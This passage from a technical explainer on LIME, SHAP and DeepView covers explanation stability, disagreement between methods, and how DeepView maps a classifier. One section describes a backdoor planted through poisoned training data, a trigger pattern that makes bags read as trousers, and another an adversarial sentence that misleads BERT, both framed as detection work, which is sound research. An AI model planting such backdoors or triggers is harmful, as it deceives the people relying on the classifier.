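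The variance of a coefficient measures how much its value changes. For income, the variance is (0.01² + 0.01²)/(2 − 1) = 0.0002, which gives a standard deviation of 0.014. Age and debt have the same variance, but it matters more for them because their weights are smaller.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

cosine = Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / (√Σ *a*ⱼ² · √Σ *b*ⱼ²) = 0.1861 / (0.4225 × 0.4416) ≈ 0.997

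A value of 1 means the weights are in exactly the same proportions. Large weights dominate the result, so the two runs score close to 1 even though the applicant's second reason has changed.

### Random seeds and narrow kernels

Seed noise normally shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbations, so halving it takes four times as many classifier runs. With a narrow kernel, even thousands of runs may not be enough. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced the problem to the way the kernel interacts with the ridge penalty. They give an image with *m* hidden superpixels the weight exp(−*m*/σ²). With 20 superpixels and a kernel width σ of 0.25, the following happens:

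1. A typical perturbation has ten hidden superpixels and a weight of e^−160, or about 10^−70.
2. An image with only one hidden superpixel has a weight of about 10^−7, but only about two perturbations in 100,000 have one or none hidden.
3. Among 1,000 perturbations, the closest typically has three hidden superpixels and weighs about nine million times as much as one with four. The regression therefore rests on a handful of images. The original image has full weight, but it can't show what any one superpixel does, because all of them are present in it.
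4. The ridge penalty stays the same size while the errors it competes with are multiplied by tiny weights. The cheapest solution is to set every coefficient close to zero.
5. The order of these tiny coefficients depends on which few images happened to be closest, so another seed produces another ranking.

A regression with a single superpixel shows how strong the penalty becomes. Let *W*₁ be the total weight of the images that contain the superpixel, *W*₀ the total weight of those that don't, and λ the strength of the penalty. The fitted coefficient is

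true effect × *S*/(*S* + λ), where *S* = *W*₁*W*₀/(*W*₁ + *W*₀)

Suppose the true effect is 0.4 and λ is 1. With 500 images of each kind, all at full weight, *S* is 250 and the coefficient is 0.398. With only the original image at full weight and one other image at a weight of 10^−7, the coefficient is 0.00000004.

Tan and colleagues used LIME to explain 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index of the top 20 superpixels between seeds was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 perturbations, and *R*² was close to zero. LIME became more stable when they removed the kernel. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because many different sets of coefficients then fit the few perturbed images that had substantial weight.

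The analysis describes 0.25 as LIME's default kernel width, but the LIME software uses that width with cosine distance, so an image with half of its superpixels hidden keeps a weight of about 0.5. The analysis is right about narrow kernels, but it probably overstates how unstable the software is with its default settings.

GLIME, a proposed remedy, builds the kernel into the sampling. It draws mostly nearby images and counts them all equally, whereas LIME also draws distant images and then discounts them. With unlimited samples, one version, GLIME-Binomial, gives the same explanation as LIME. It hides each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), which is 1.8% at a kernel width σ of 0.5.

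At a kernel width of 0.25, GLIME gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples. But at that width, the formula for GLIME-Binomial gives each superpixel only about a one in nine million chance of being hidden. With 20 superpixels, 400 samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original photograph. Explanations fitted to identical pictures will agree, but they can't show which superpixel matters. Better evidence for the approach comes from wider kernels, where GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME, and from a version that adds random noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels.

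### Settings and small changes to the input

The number of samples affects only the noise, but the other settings change the values the weights converge to. The explanation of the shape detector, for example, depends on whether the segmentation puts the shape into one superpixel or several. Both explanations are correct averages, and a reader who can see the segmentation can interpret either. Changing the kernel width can also make an important column vanish from the explanation.

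A small change to the input may require a new explanation. Suppose a decision tree uses debts only if the applicant earns less than 30,000. Debts can then affect the prediction for someone who earns 29,900 but not for someone who earns 30,100, so a faithful explanation of the tree has to change abruptly between them.

LIME's binning can also be at fault, because it can make an explanation change abruptly where the classifier does not. For the linear function, LIME's default settings gave weights of opposite sign at 1 and −1.

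Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured both kinds of stability for LIME with a linear surrogate. On the iris data, repeated explanations of the same flower had an average cosine similarity of 0.994, while explanations of a flower and its two nearest neighbours averaged 0.743. For handwritten digits, the figures were 0.980 and 0.654. Sampling noise can't account for gaps this large, but the comparison doesn't show whether the network treats the neighbours differently or LIME exaggerates the difference.

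### Ways to make explanations more stable

Using more perturbations can reduce seed noise. S-LIME (stabilised LIME) adds them until a statistical test indicates that a fresh sample is unlikely to select different features. Tan and colleagues object that this takes much more computing time. It also can't correct a misleading average, because more samples only make the estimate of that average more precise.

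DLIME (deterministic LIME) removes the randomness. It sorts the training records into clusters, finds the cluster of the record nearest to the target, and fits the linear model to the real records in that cluster. The same input always receives the same explanation, but the cluster may extend far beyond the target's surroundings.

OptiLIME searches for the kernel width that gives the best combination of stability and fidelity. But the width also determines what the explanation describes. A width could score well on stability even if it gave an important column a weight near zero, because it would do so in every run.

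Two methods with similar names use Bayesian statistics. BayLIME combines the evidence from the perturbations with prior expectations about the weights, which makes the weights steadier but can bias them if the expectations are wrong. BayesLIME reports a range of plausible values for each weight, so the user can see the noise. If the range includes both positive and negative values, the direction of the effect remains uncertain. A narrow range doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. For "not good" with equal weights, the range would narrow to around +0.1 for "good", and most readers would still misunderstand that number.

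Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared several of these methods on eight tabular data sets. Stability is the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, and fidelity is *R*². The last two columns are averages of their published scores:

| Method | Stability, breast cancer | Fidelity, breast cancer | Stability, all eight | Fidelity, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.997 | 0.527 | 0.994 | 0.51 |
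| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.435 | 1.000 | 0.48 |
| OptiLIME | 0.980 | 0.559 | 0.980 | 0.51 |
| BayLIME | 0.940 | 0.739 | 0.937 | 0.60 |
| GLIME | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.994 | 0.66 |

Ordinary LIME was already so stable by this measure that the remedies could hardly improve it, and OptiLIME and BayLIME made it slightly less stable. By contrast, the Jaccard index for photographs was 0.4. Besides the narrow kernel, one reason for the difference is probably that changes among small weights hardly affect cosine similarity but can alter a list of the top 20 superpixels, many of which have small weights.

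Locally invariant explanations (LINEX) address changes between nearby inputs as well as seed noise. In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) draw two random samples from the same set of perturbations and fit a linear model to each, in a procedure that makes the two models compete. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a feature gets zero weight if the two samples on their own would give it opposite signs, and the smaller of the two weights if the signs agree. For example, weights of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.2, while 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.

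On the iris data, the average difference between the weights of neighbouring flowers fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044 with LINEX. Averaging LIME's explanations over the two samples reduced it to 0.143. Part of LINEX's improvement comes from its smaller weights, because smaller weights have smaller differences, and explanations with only zeros would score perfectly. But the signs of the weights also became more consistent, and LINEX's error at the target input was about the same as LIME's (0.013 against 0.015).

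LINEX did worse on small pictures of clothing. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared it with MeLIME, a variant of LIME that uses realistic perturbations, and gave both methods the same kind of perturbations. The error at the target was 0.100 for LINEX and 0.001 for MeLIME. They argue that LINEX still highlighted the important parts of the pictures, but that is a judgement about plausibility. Dropping features with inconsistent effects is a sensible precaution when someone wants advice on what to change, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the classifier responds to a feature in opposite ways.

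### Stable explanations can be unfaithful

The breast-cancer scores show that stable explanations can still have low fidelity. LIME's explanations were nearly identical from run to run, scoring 0.997 for stability, but the surrogate reproduced only about half of the variation in the network's outputs. DLIME was perfectly stable and had the lowest fidelity in the table. A linear model can be stable because it is too rigid to follow the classifier, so it misses the same details every time.

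High fidelity doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene (2026) explained classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They repeated each explanation 30 times and compared the top ten features across runs. When they used a decision tree as the surrogate for another decision tree, with perturbations drawn from a normal distribution, *R*² was close to 1 but the Jaccard index was only 0.71. Possibly only a few features mattered, and the remaining places in the top ten were filled by chance.

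Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs may even help, because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. Finding that explanation would require running the explainer several times and scoring the results. A user who sees a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the better ones.

Burger's comparison of sampling methods for 250 census records shows how far an explanation can change while its fidelity stays the same. The classifier was a random forest with six features. Burger first fitted LIME's surrogate to 1,500 samples from the real records nearest to each person. He then changed the samples and recorded how often a different feature came out on top. The error is the squared disagreement on other real records nearby:

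| Samples | Top feature changed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original draw | – | 0.0064 |
| Second draw from the same records | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categories shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Sampling noise alone changed the top feature in the explanation for 8% of people. Shuffling the columns roughly doubled that rate but barely changed the error, so the error can't be used to tell which of the two top features is right. Burger notes that neither has to be wrong, since different linear models can capture different aspects of a non-linear classifier.

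LIME's own sampler changed the top feature from the original explanation more often than the 83% expected from picking one of the six features at random, so noise is an unlikely cause. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because LIME's sampler differs from the others in several ways at once, including how widely it samples and which population it draws from. Burger doesn't treat the result as a judgment of LIME in general.

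### When LIME and SHAP disagree

SHAP calculates a feature's share by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that feature makes. In the "not good" example, the empty text has a probability of 0.5. If "good" comes first, it raises the probability to 0.9, a change of +0.4. If "good" comes after "not", it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, a change of −0.2. Its share is the average, +0.1. The share of "not" is the average of −0.1 and −0.7, which is −0.4. The two shares add up to the change in probability from the empty text to the full one, since 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2.

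LIME gives the same weights as SHAP if all four texts count equally, but with the steepest kernel it gives "good" a weight of −0.15, while SHAP gives it a positive weight. The signs differ even though both methods use the same four outputs and neither involves randomness. SHAP divides the whole difference in output between the empty text and the full text among the words, while LIME with a steep kernel mostly describes the effect of deleting a word from the full text.

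Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanations, 21 of whom had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one of the 25 accepted that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable, but many still expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

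Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, four gradient-based methods and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the shares from a sample of feature combinations. They used enough samples to make seed noise an unlikely cause of disagreement. The results depended heavily on the type of data:

- **Tables:** For a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Two lists of the top five features always had at least three in common, because there were only seven features.
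- **Text:** For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top superpixels. Two of the gradient-based methods, which rank single pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more about complex models because those models are harder to approximate. This can explain at most part of the disagreement, because the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, sometimes about as much as about the network. A logistic regression is simple enough to read directly, so at least some of the disagreement must come from the methods themselves.

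Some methods give different explanations because they measure different things. For the function 10*x* at *x* = 0, the gradient is 10 because increasing *x* by 1 raises the output by 10. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input and gives 0, because the current value of *x* adds nothing to the output. Both results are correct, but a chart that labels them both "importance" hides the difference.

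Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that LIME and KernelSHAP also react differently to the same change. He trained a random forest on census data and rounded people's ages before passing them to the forest. He tried six ways of rounding, the coarsest of which left only three possible values, and explained the predictions for 120 people. To measure how much the explanations vary by chance, he reran each method on the unrounded data with different random seeds. Rounding typically changed KernelSHAP's value for age by more than this chance variation in all six versions, but it did so for LIME's value in only two.

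One of Patel's explanations is that SHAP's values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. When the forest's output changes, at least one value must change too, unless the average moves by the same amount. In LIME, the constant term can absorb the change instead. Consistent with this, changes in KernelSHAP's values tracked changes in the forest's output fairly closely, while changes in LIME's values hardly did. Patel's experiment can't rule out other causes, such as LIME's straight line smoothing over the steps the rounding creates.

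Patel's results also show how differences in the number of inputs can distort a comparison of stability. LIME's weight for age was about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP's, measured as a share of all the weights. But KernelSHAP combined 1,500 sets of features with 40 background records each, for a total of 60,000 inputs, while LIME used 5,000. With 12 times as many perturbations, LIME's noise would probably fall by a factor of about 3.5, which would remove most of the gap.

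Users have no established way to settle a disagreement between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with a background in machine learning. In 86% of the answers, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as evidence that a result isn't an artefact of one technique, though not as proof that it is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide superpixels and fit a linear model to the classifier's outputs. If the classifier responds to the hidden areas themselves, the two methods may agree for that reason alone.

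## How does DeepView draw a map of a classifier?

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, while a DeepView map shows many at once. The map looks like a textbook scatter plot, where every position is an actual input, but DeepView has to construct the inputs that correspond to positions in its background.

### Why a direct plot is impossible

Even for photographs as small as those in CIFAR-10, nobody can run a network on every possible image. Colouring only a flat slice through the space of images can't show how the network treats 300 photographs, because a plane that passes through three of them will almost certainly miss a fourth.

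Standard dimensionality reduction methods place the photographs in the plane and try to keep similar ones close together. Two dimensions can't preserve every similarity, and these methods don't use the classifier to choose which ones to keep. Schulz and colleagues warn that the methods may preserve differences in brightness and lose the properties that distinguish one object from another.

The map's background is also hard to fill in, because a projection gives each photograph a position but doesn't determine which image belongs at an empty one. There is also no continuous two-way correspondence between the plane and a space with more dimensions, so any map can show only a thin, selected part of what the classifier does.

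Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer had already drawn such maps for simpler classifiers in *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers* (2015). Their method had to estimate how densely the data fill the input space, which is infeasible for inputs as large as photographs. DeepView does not need this estimate.

### The four steps

DeepView works as follows:

1. Place the chosen inputs in the plane, taking into account how the network classifies them.
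2. Lay a regular grid over the plane, and turn every grid position into a synthetic input.
3. Run the network on each synthetic input and record the class probabilities.
4. Colour each grid position by the most probable class, with stronger colour where the network is more certain.

DeepView measures certainty by the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. With two classes, it is 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and at its maximum of 0.69 if both are 0.5. Decision boundaries therefore appear as pale strips between coloured areas.

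The chosen inputs appear on top as dots in the colour of their true class, so a dot whose colour differs from its background usually marks a misclassified input. In the software package that Schulz and colleagues published, the user can click on a dot to see the input. The default grid has 100 positions in each direction, so colouring the background takes 10,000 classifier runs.

### A distance that follows the classifier

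DeepView first measures how far apart two inputs are. For images, the usual measure is the Euclidean distance between the pixel values, which doesn't depend on the classifier. DeepView combines this distance with a measure of how much the network's predictions change along the path from one input to the other.

To compare two sets of class probabilities *p* and *q*, DeepView uses the Jensen-Shannon distance:

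*d*_JS(*p*, *q*) = √( [KL(*p*, *m*) + KL(*q*, *m*)] / 2 ), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and KL(*p*, *m*) = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 if each set has all its probability on a different class. If the two sets are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), *m* is 0.5 for both classes. Each KL term is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.368, and the distance is √0.368 ≈ 0.607.

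DeepView doesn't simply compare the two ends. It divides the straight line between inputs *x* and *y* into *n* equal steps, with points *p*₀ = *x*, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ = *y*, and adds up what happens on each:

*d*(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ [ (1 − λ) · *d*_JS(*f*(*p*ᵢ₋₁), *f*(*p*ᵢ)) + λ · *d*_S(*p*ᵢ₋₁, *p*ᵢ) ]

Here *f* gives the network's class probabilities, *d*_S is the ordinary distance, and λ sets the balance between the two parts.

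Suppose that two inputs lie at an ordinary distance of 1, that there are two steps and that λ is 0.65. The ordinary part then always contributes 0.65 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.65. The rest depends on the probability of class A along the line:

| Probability of A at start, midpoint and end | From changes in prediction | From ordinary distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
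| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.35 × 0.607 = 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 2 × 0.35 × 0.607 = 0.42 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

In the last row, both inputs belong to class A with the same probability, yet they are farther apart than the two inputs in the second row, which belong to different classes. Comparing only the ends of the path would have given a smaller distance, 0.65. The path matters because two inputs of the same class may lie in separate regions with another class in between, and a map should keep such regions apart. In a toy example by Schulz and colleagues, the distance was 0.06 between two inputs in the same region and 1.01 between two inputs of the same class in different regions.

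Strictly, the distance should be measured along the shortest path of any shape, but DeepView uses a straight line because it is quick to compute. If a small region of class B lies between the two inputs, a path around it may give a smaller distance. In the example, a path that stays where the probability of A is 0.9 adds only 0.65 to the distance per unit of length, so it would give a smaller distance than the straight line even if it were 1.6 times as long. The straight line can therefore exaggerate the distance between inputs that are connected by a curved region.

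Too few steps can cause the opposite error. With the software's default of five, DeepView tests the line at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so it would miss an island that extended only from 0.45 to 0.55. More steps would catch it but take longer. Five steps require four intermediate inputs for each pair, so a map of 300 images, which form 44,850 pairs, takes about 180,000 classifier runs. Doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the number of runs. For a map of 600 images, Schulz and colleagues needed around 90 seconds to compute the distances on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

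The intermediate images are also unrealistic. The image halfway between a photograph of a ship and one of a car is a double exposure, with each photograph at half brightness. The distance therefore has the same weakness as LIME's weights, since both depend on the network's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

Without the ordinary distance (λ = 0), two inputs would be at distance zero whenever the prediction stayed constant between them, so thousands of different ships might share one position on the map. With only the ordinary distance (λ = 1), the classifier would have no influence on the layout. Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and chose the largest one at which neighbouring dots still mostly had the same predicted class, which was 0.65 for both of their image collections.

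The DeepView paper also proves that, for a smooth classifier and λ = 0, the exact distance is proportional to one based on the Fisher metric, an established measure of how quickly probabilities change. Earlier methods calculated that metric from gradients, but DeepView doesn't need them, so it can also handle classifiers whose outputs jump, such as decision trees.

### From distances to positions

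UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) turns the distances into positions. McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced this general method for drawing high-dimensional data in 2018. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) divides it into two steps, building a graph and then laying it out.

The graph links each input to its neighbours, and the strength of a link depends on how close the neighbour is by local standards. Seen from input *i*, the link to *j* has the strength

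exp( −max(*d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)² − ρᵢ, 0) / σᵢ )

where ρᵢ is the squared distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ adapts to how crowded the surroundings are. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, even if it is far away in absolute terms. The link may look different from the other end, so UMAP combines the two strengths *a* and *b* into *a* + *b* − *ab*. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, become 0.9.

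UMAP then looks for positions in the plane that reproduce these strengths. On the map, two dots at distance *r* have a strength of 1/(1 + *ar*²ᵇ), where *a* and *b* are now settings. If both are 1, the strength is 0.9 at a distance of one third, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3. UMAP adds a penalty for each pair whose strength on the map differs from its strength in the graph. For a pair with a strength of 0.9 in the graph, the penalty is zero if the dots are one third apart and 1.76 if they are 3 apart. UMAP shifts the dots to reduce the total penalty, which pulls strongly linked dots together and pushes unlinked ones apart.

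DeepView changes only the distance that UMAP uses. Schulz and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 30. According to *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection* (2021), larger neighbourhoods preserve more of the overall arrangement but sometimes lose local detail. The map's axes have no units, and a dot's position has meaning only in relation to the other dots.

### From positions back to inputs

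To colour the background, DeepView needs an inverse projection, which turns any position in the plane into an input. It uses a weighted average:

synthetic input at position *y* = Σ *u*ᵢ(*y*) · θᵢ

Each of the chosen inputs has one prototype θᵢ. The weights *u*ᵢ(*y*) add up to 1, and a prototype gets more weight the closer its dot is to *y*. For images, DeepView takes the average pixel by pixel.

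Schulz and colleagues derive this formula by reversing UMAP, looking for the input whose links to the data best match the links of position *y* on the map. They show that one part of the penalty for mismatches becomes negligible when inputs consist of many numbers. The rest is a weighted sum of squared distances to the prototypes, which is minimised by their weighted average.

The prototypes are not the original images. DeepView chooses them so that the average at each dot comes out as the image that belongs there. Suppose there are only two images, and that a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.3 in one and 0.6 in the other. At each dot, the dot's own prototype has a weight of 0.8 and the other has 0.2. The prototypes then have to satisfy

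0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ = 0.3 and 0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ = 0.6

which gives θ₁ = 0.2 and θ₂ = 0.7. The prototypes exaggerate the difference between the images to make up for the blending. Midway between the dots, both weights are 0.5 and the pixel has a brightness of 0.45. If the two images had a brightness of 0.1 and 0.9, θ₁ would be negative, so a prototype need not be a possible image.

A setting determines how fast the weights fall with distance. If they fall quickly, most positions show something close to the nearest image, and the picture changes abruptly between dots. If they fall slowly, the images blend smoothly, but the originals are harder to reproduce. Schulz and colleagues chose the smoothest version that still gave nearly all images their correct predicted class at their own dots.

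The classifier influences the inverse projection only through the positions of the dots. Two neighbouring dots may represent ships that the network treats alike but that differ in colour and outline, and a point between them will map to a blend of both images. Together, the synthetic images form a curved surface in the space of images, and the background shows how the network classifies the images on that surface.

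### A pocket of cars among the ships

The CIFAR-10 demonstration used a ResNet-20, which classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. Schulz and colleagues mapped 300 randomly selected images and an adversarial example, a picture of a ship that they had altered slightly so that the network classified it as a car.

One class had an especially complicated boundary on the map, and it was also the class the network recognised least reliably, with 83.2% of images correct. The adversarial example lay in a small patch of "car" in the middle of the "ship" area. Schulz and colleagues zoomed in and looked at the synthetic images at eight positions nearby. Four of them looked much alike, but the network classified them in turn as ship (100%), car (66%), car (100%) and ship (99%). To a person, the images inside the patch still looked like ships.

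Other positions revealed different weaknesses. At one, near an area classified as "bird", the synthetic image looked like a bird, but the network classified it as a ship with 100% certainty. At another, the image showed a ship below an area of intense blue, and the network labelled it a plane with a probability of only 43%. Schulz and colleagues suspected that the blue was responsible and suggested checking this with a method that highlights important pixels.

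The patch of "car" shows answers the network did give. But Schulz and colleagues had put the adversarial example there themselves and knew where to look. Without it, the map might not have shown the patch, because the synthetic images around a dot are blends in which that dot's own prototype has a large share.

### A hidden pattern on bags

The other demonstration concerned a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. Schulz and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. They added a small pattern to some of the bags in the training data and relabelled these as trousers. A four-layer network learned the rule. It still classified 90% of clean test images correctly, so its accuracy gave little reason for suspicion.

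They then mapped 600 test images, 20 of which contained the pattern. Much of the map looked as expected, with different kinds of shoes in one corner and T-shirts overlapping with shirts. But some of the trousers lay next to the bags, although the two look nothing alike. The reason was visible in the synthetic images, which showed ordinary trousers at some positions in the "trousers" area and bags with a pattern in the top right corner at others. The network classified these bags as trousers with 100% certainty. A little farther on, the prediction changed to "bag".

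This is a stronger result than the first one because the map revealed a rule, not just one odd image. LIME might also have highlighted the corner, but only if the user had thought to ask about one of the 20 images. DeepView similarly needed images with the pattern in its selection, because its synthetic images are averages of prototypes fitted to the selected images. A map of 600 clean images would very probably not have contained the pattern. Someone who checks a network for backdoors usually doesn't have examples of the trigger, unless they examine inputs the network has received in use or the poisoned training data.

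### Sentences instead of images

DeepView has to blend inputs, and sentences can't be blended directly. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies DeepView to the output of BERT, a language network that converts a text into lists of numbers, or vectors. One of these vectors belongs to a marker that BERT places at the start of every text, and it serves as a summary of the text. DeepView takes this summary vector as the input and maps only the small classifier that follows. For the ordinary part of the distance, the paper uses cosine distance, which is more common for such vectors.

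In the networks that Roberts and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task), the remaining classifier was a single linear layer. Nearly all the complicated processing therefore happens before the part that DeepView maps, so the map mainly shows how BERT has arranged the sentences. Viewers can read the text behind each dot, but they can't inspect the background as they can with photographs, because a synthetic vector doesn't correspond to any readable sentence.

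Roberts and colleagues compared values of λ on seven language tasks, with 250 texts per map. When BERT itself had not been trained for the task, the layout depended heavily on the classifier's influence. With λ = 1, the five nearest dots predicted the wrong class for 27% of texts on average, compared with 2% at λ = 0.8. For fine-tuned networks, the figure was about 2% at both values. Fine-tuning had evidently already sorted the vectors by class, so ordinary distances were enough. Roberts and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 for these networks, which also saves most of the computing time because DeepView no longer has to run the classifier along the lines between inputs.

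In one test, researchers hid an altered sentence among 5,000 sentences from film reviews. It was a negative comment with a random web address added, a known way to mislead such classifiers. They looked for pale areas on the map, where the classifier was uncertain, zoomed in on the largest and read its sentences starting from the palest side. The fifth was the altered sentence. They also found a sentence from the original data that seemed to contain typing errors.

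Five sentences out of 5,000 is a short search, but this was a single trial by people who knew there was something to find. They also didn't compare the search with sorting the sentences by the classifier's uncertainty, which requires no map. An altered sentence that the classifier got wrong with high confidence wouldn't have appeared in a pale area.

Roberts and colleagues also used DeepView to investigate why a BERT trained on all seven tasks at once did better on RTE, a small collection of sentence pairs, than one trained on RTE alone, with an accuracy of 0.76 against 0.68. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the summary vectors which collection a text came from, and mapped that classifier. On the map, RTE overlapped with MNLI, a larger collection in which the task is also to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A table of the simple classifier's errors showed the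 same overlap. They then took a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, left it unchanged and trained only a new final layer on RTE. The accuracy was again 0.76, which supports the idea that MNLI was the source of the improvement. The map alone could only suggest this.

### Later uses

Researchers have since used DeepView mostly to illustrate or check other work. Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, redesigned the first layer of a ResNet-20 to make it harder to fool. Under one common attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 27% to 60%, while its accuracy on normal images fell from 91% to 83%. They mapped the original and redesigned networks with the same 300 adversarial images. The original network's map had scattered regions and mostly misclassified dots, while the redesigned network's map had far fewer errors. The maps make the difference easy to see, but it was already clear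 from the accuracy figures. A viewer can't compare positions across the two maps, because each network produces its own distances and therefore its own layout.

The maps also mark dots where the background is unreliable. If the network's prediction for the actual image differs from the background colour, the dot has a ring in the colour of the predicted class. If the ring matches the dot, the network is right about the image and the background is wrong. If the ring is a third colour, the network has misclassified the image and the background shows a different class from the one it predicted.

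*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) develops a method to find points on the decision boundary, which serve as starting points for integrated gradients, and uses DeepView to check the results. For data with three features and for simulated brain images with 5,290 features, the points fell in the pale boundary areas of the map, as they should. For two interlocking spirals, DeepView didn't locate the boundary correctly, although an exact method confirmed that the points were on the true boundary. Spirals are hard for a distance based on straight lines because a line between two points on the same arm often crosses the other arm.

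The most recent application is to knowledge graphs, which store facts such as who is whose mother. In *A Possible Human-Centered Embedding Space Search in Degenerate Clifford Algebras*, Roberts, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of turning the people in a family data set into vectors. They used only Euclidean distance for the layout, so the classifier affected the colours but not the positions. Two of the five versions grouped people with the same label more clearly on the maps. The same two remained the most accurate after the researchers deleted up to 80% of the known members of a class, such as "grandmother", and retrained the models. Here too, the people who built the system read the maps themselves, and they say a user study is still necessary.

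## When does a DeepView map mislead?

A DeepView map can mislead viewers into assuming that the network would classify a real input the same way as the synthetic input at the same position on the map, or that the regions on the map have the same shapes as the network's decision regions.

### Three quality scores

Schulz and colleagues score their maps with three tests:

1. Predict each dot's class from its five nearest neighbours on the map, and count how often the result matches the network's prediction for the actual image.
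2. Turn each dot back into a synthetic image, run the network on it, and count how often the synthetic image gets the same class as the actual one. This test uses the images from which DeepView built the inverse projection.
3. Repeat the second test with images that DeepView did not use for the inverse projection.

On CIFAR-10, the DeepView map scored 96.3% on the first test. A map based on Euclidean distances scored 18.3%, and random guessing among ten classes would score about 10%. DeepView scored 99.5% on the second test and 83.3% on the third. Schulz and colleagues used 70% of the data to build the map, so with 300 images the last two scores correspond to one error among 210 images and 15 among the 90 held out. With so few held-out images, the true rate on the third test could plausibly lie between 74% and 90%.

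The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks, because DeepView chooses its prototypes to reproduce the images at exactly those dots. The held-out score is a better guide to the background between the dots, where about one position in six had the wrong colour for its image. On Fashion-MNIST, the two scores were 98.6% and 95.0%. The gap may be smaller because a blend of two greyscale shirts still looks like a shirt, unlike the blur produced by blending two colour photographs.

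Even the held-out score covers only positions where a real image landed. The wide gaps between groups of dots contain no real images, so the scores don't show whether the colour is reliable there.

### Separation that is partly built in

The first score measures whether neighbouring dots have the same predicted class, but DeepView already uses the network's predictions to calculate distance. Schulz and colleagues also used this score to choose λ, the setting that balances predictions against ordinary distance.

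Two nearly identical images have an ordinary distance close to 0. If the network assigns them to different classes with complete certainty, the changes in prediction along the line between them add up to at least √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83, however many steps DeepView uses. With λ = 0.65, DeepView's distance between them is therefore at least 0.35 × 0.83 ≈ 0.29. Two images with the same prediction all along the line between them would need an ordinary distance of about 0.45 to be that far apart.

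A gap between two classes on the map is therefore evidence that the network separates them, but it doesn't show that the classes are separate in the data or that the network has a good reason to separate them. In the language maps by Roberts and colleagues, for example, the classes for networks without fine-tuning separated only once the distance included predictions, although the texts and the networks stayed the same. The background's error at the dots also fell from 31% to 3%.

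Redrawing the map with λ = 1 is a simple control. If the classes stay apart, as they did for the fine-tuned networks, the separation already exists in the ordinary distances. If they mix, as on CIFAR-10, the gaps in the original map come from the network's predictions. Even then, the classes might be separate by some better measure, since pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor way to compare photographs.

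### A thin sheet through the input space

*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) examines how much of the input space such maps cover, comparing DeepView with two other methods. Decision Boundary Maps (DBM) place the data with an ordinary projection and train a neural network to turn positions back into inputs. Supervised Decision Boundary Maps (SDBM) train the projection and its inverse together.

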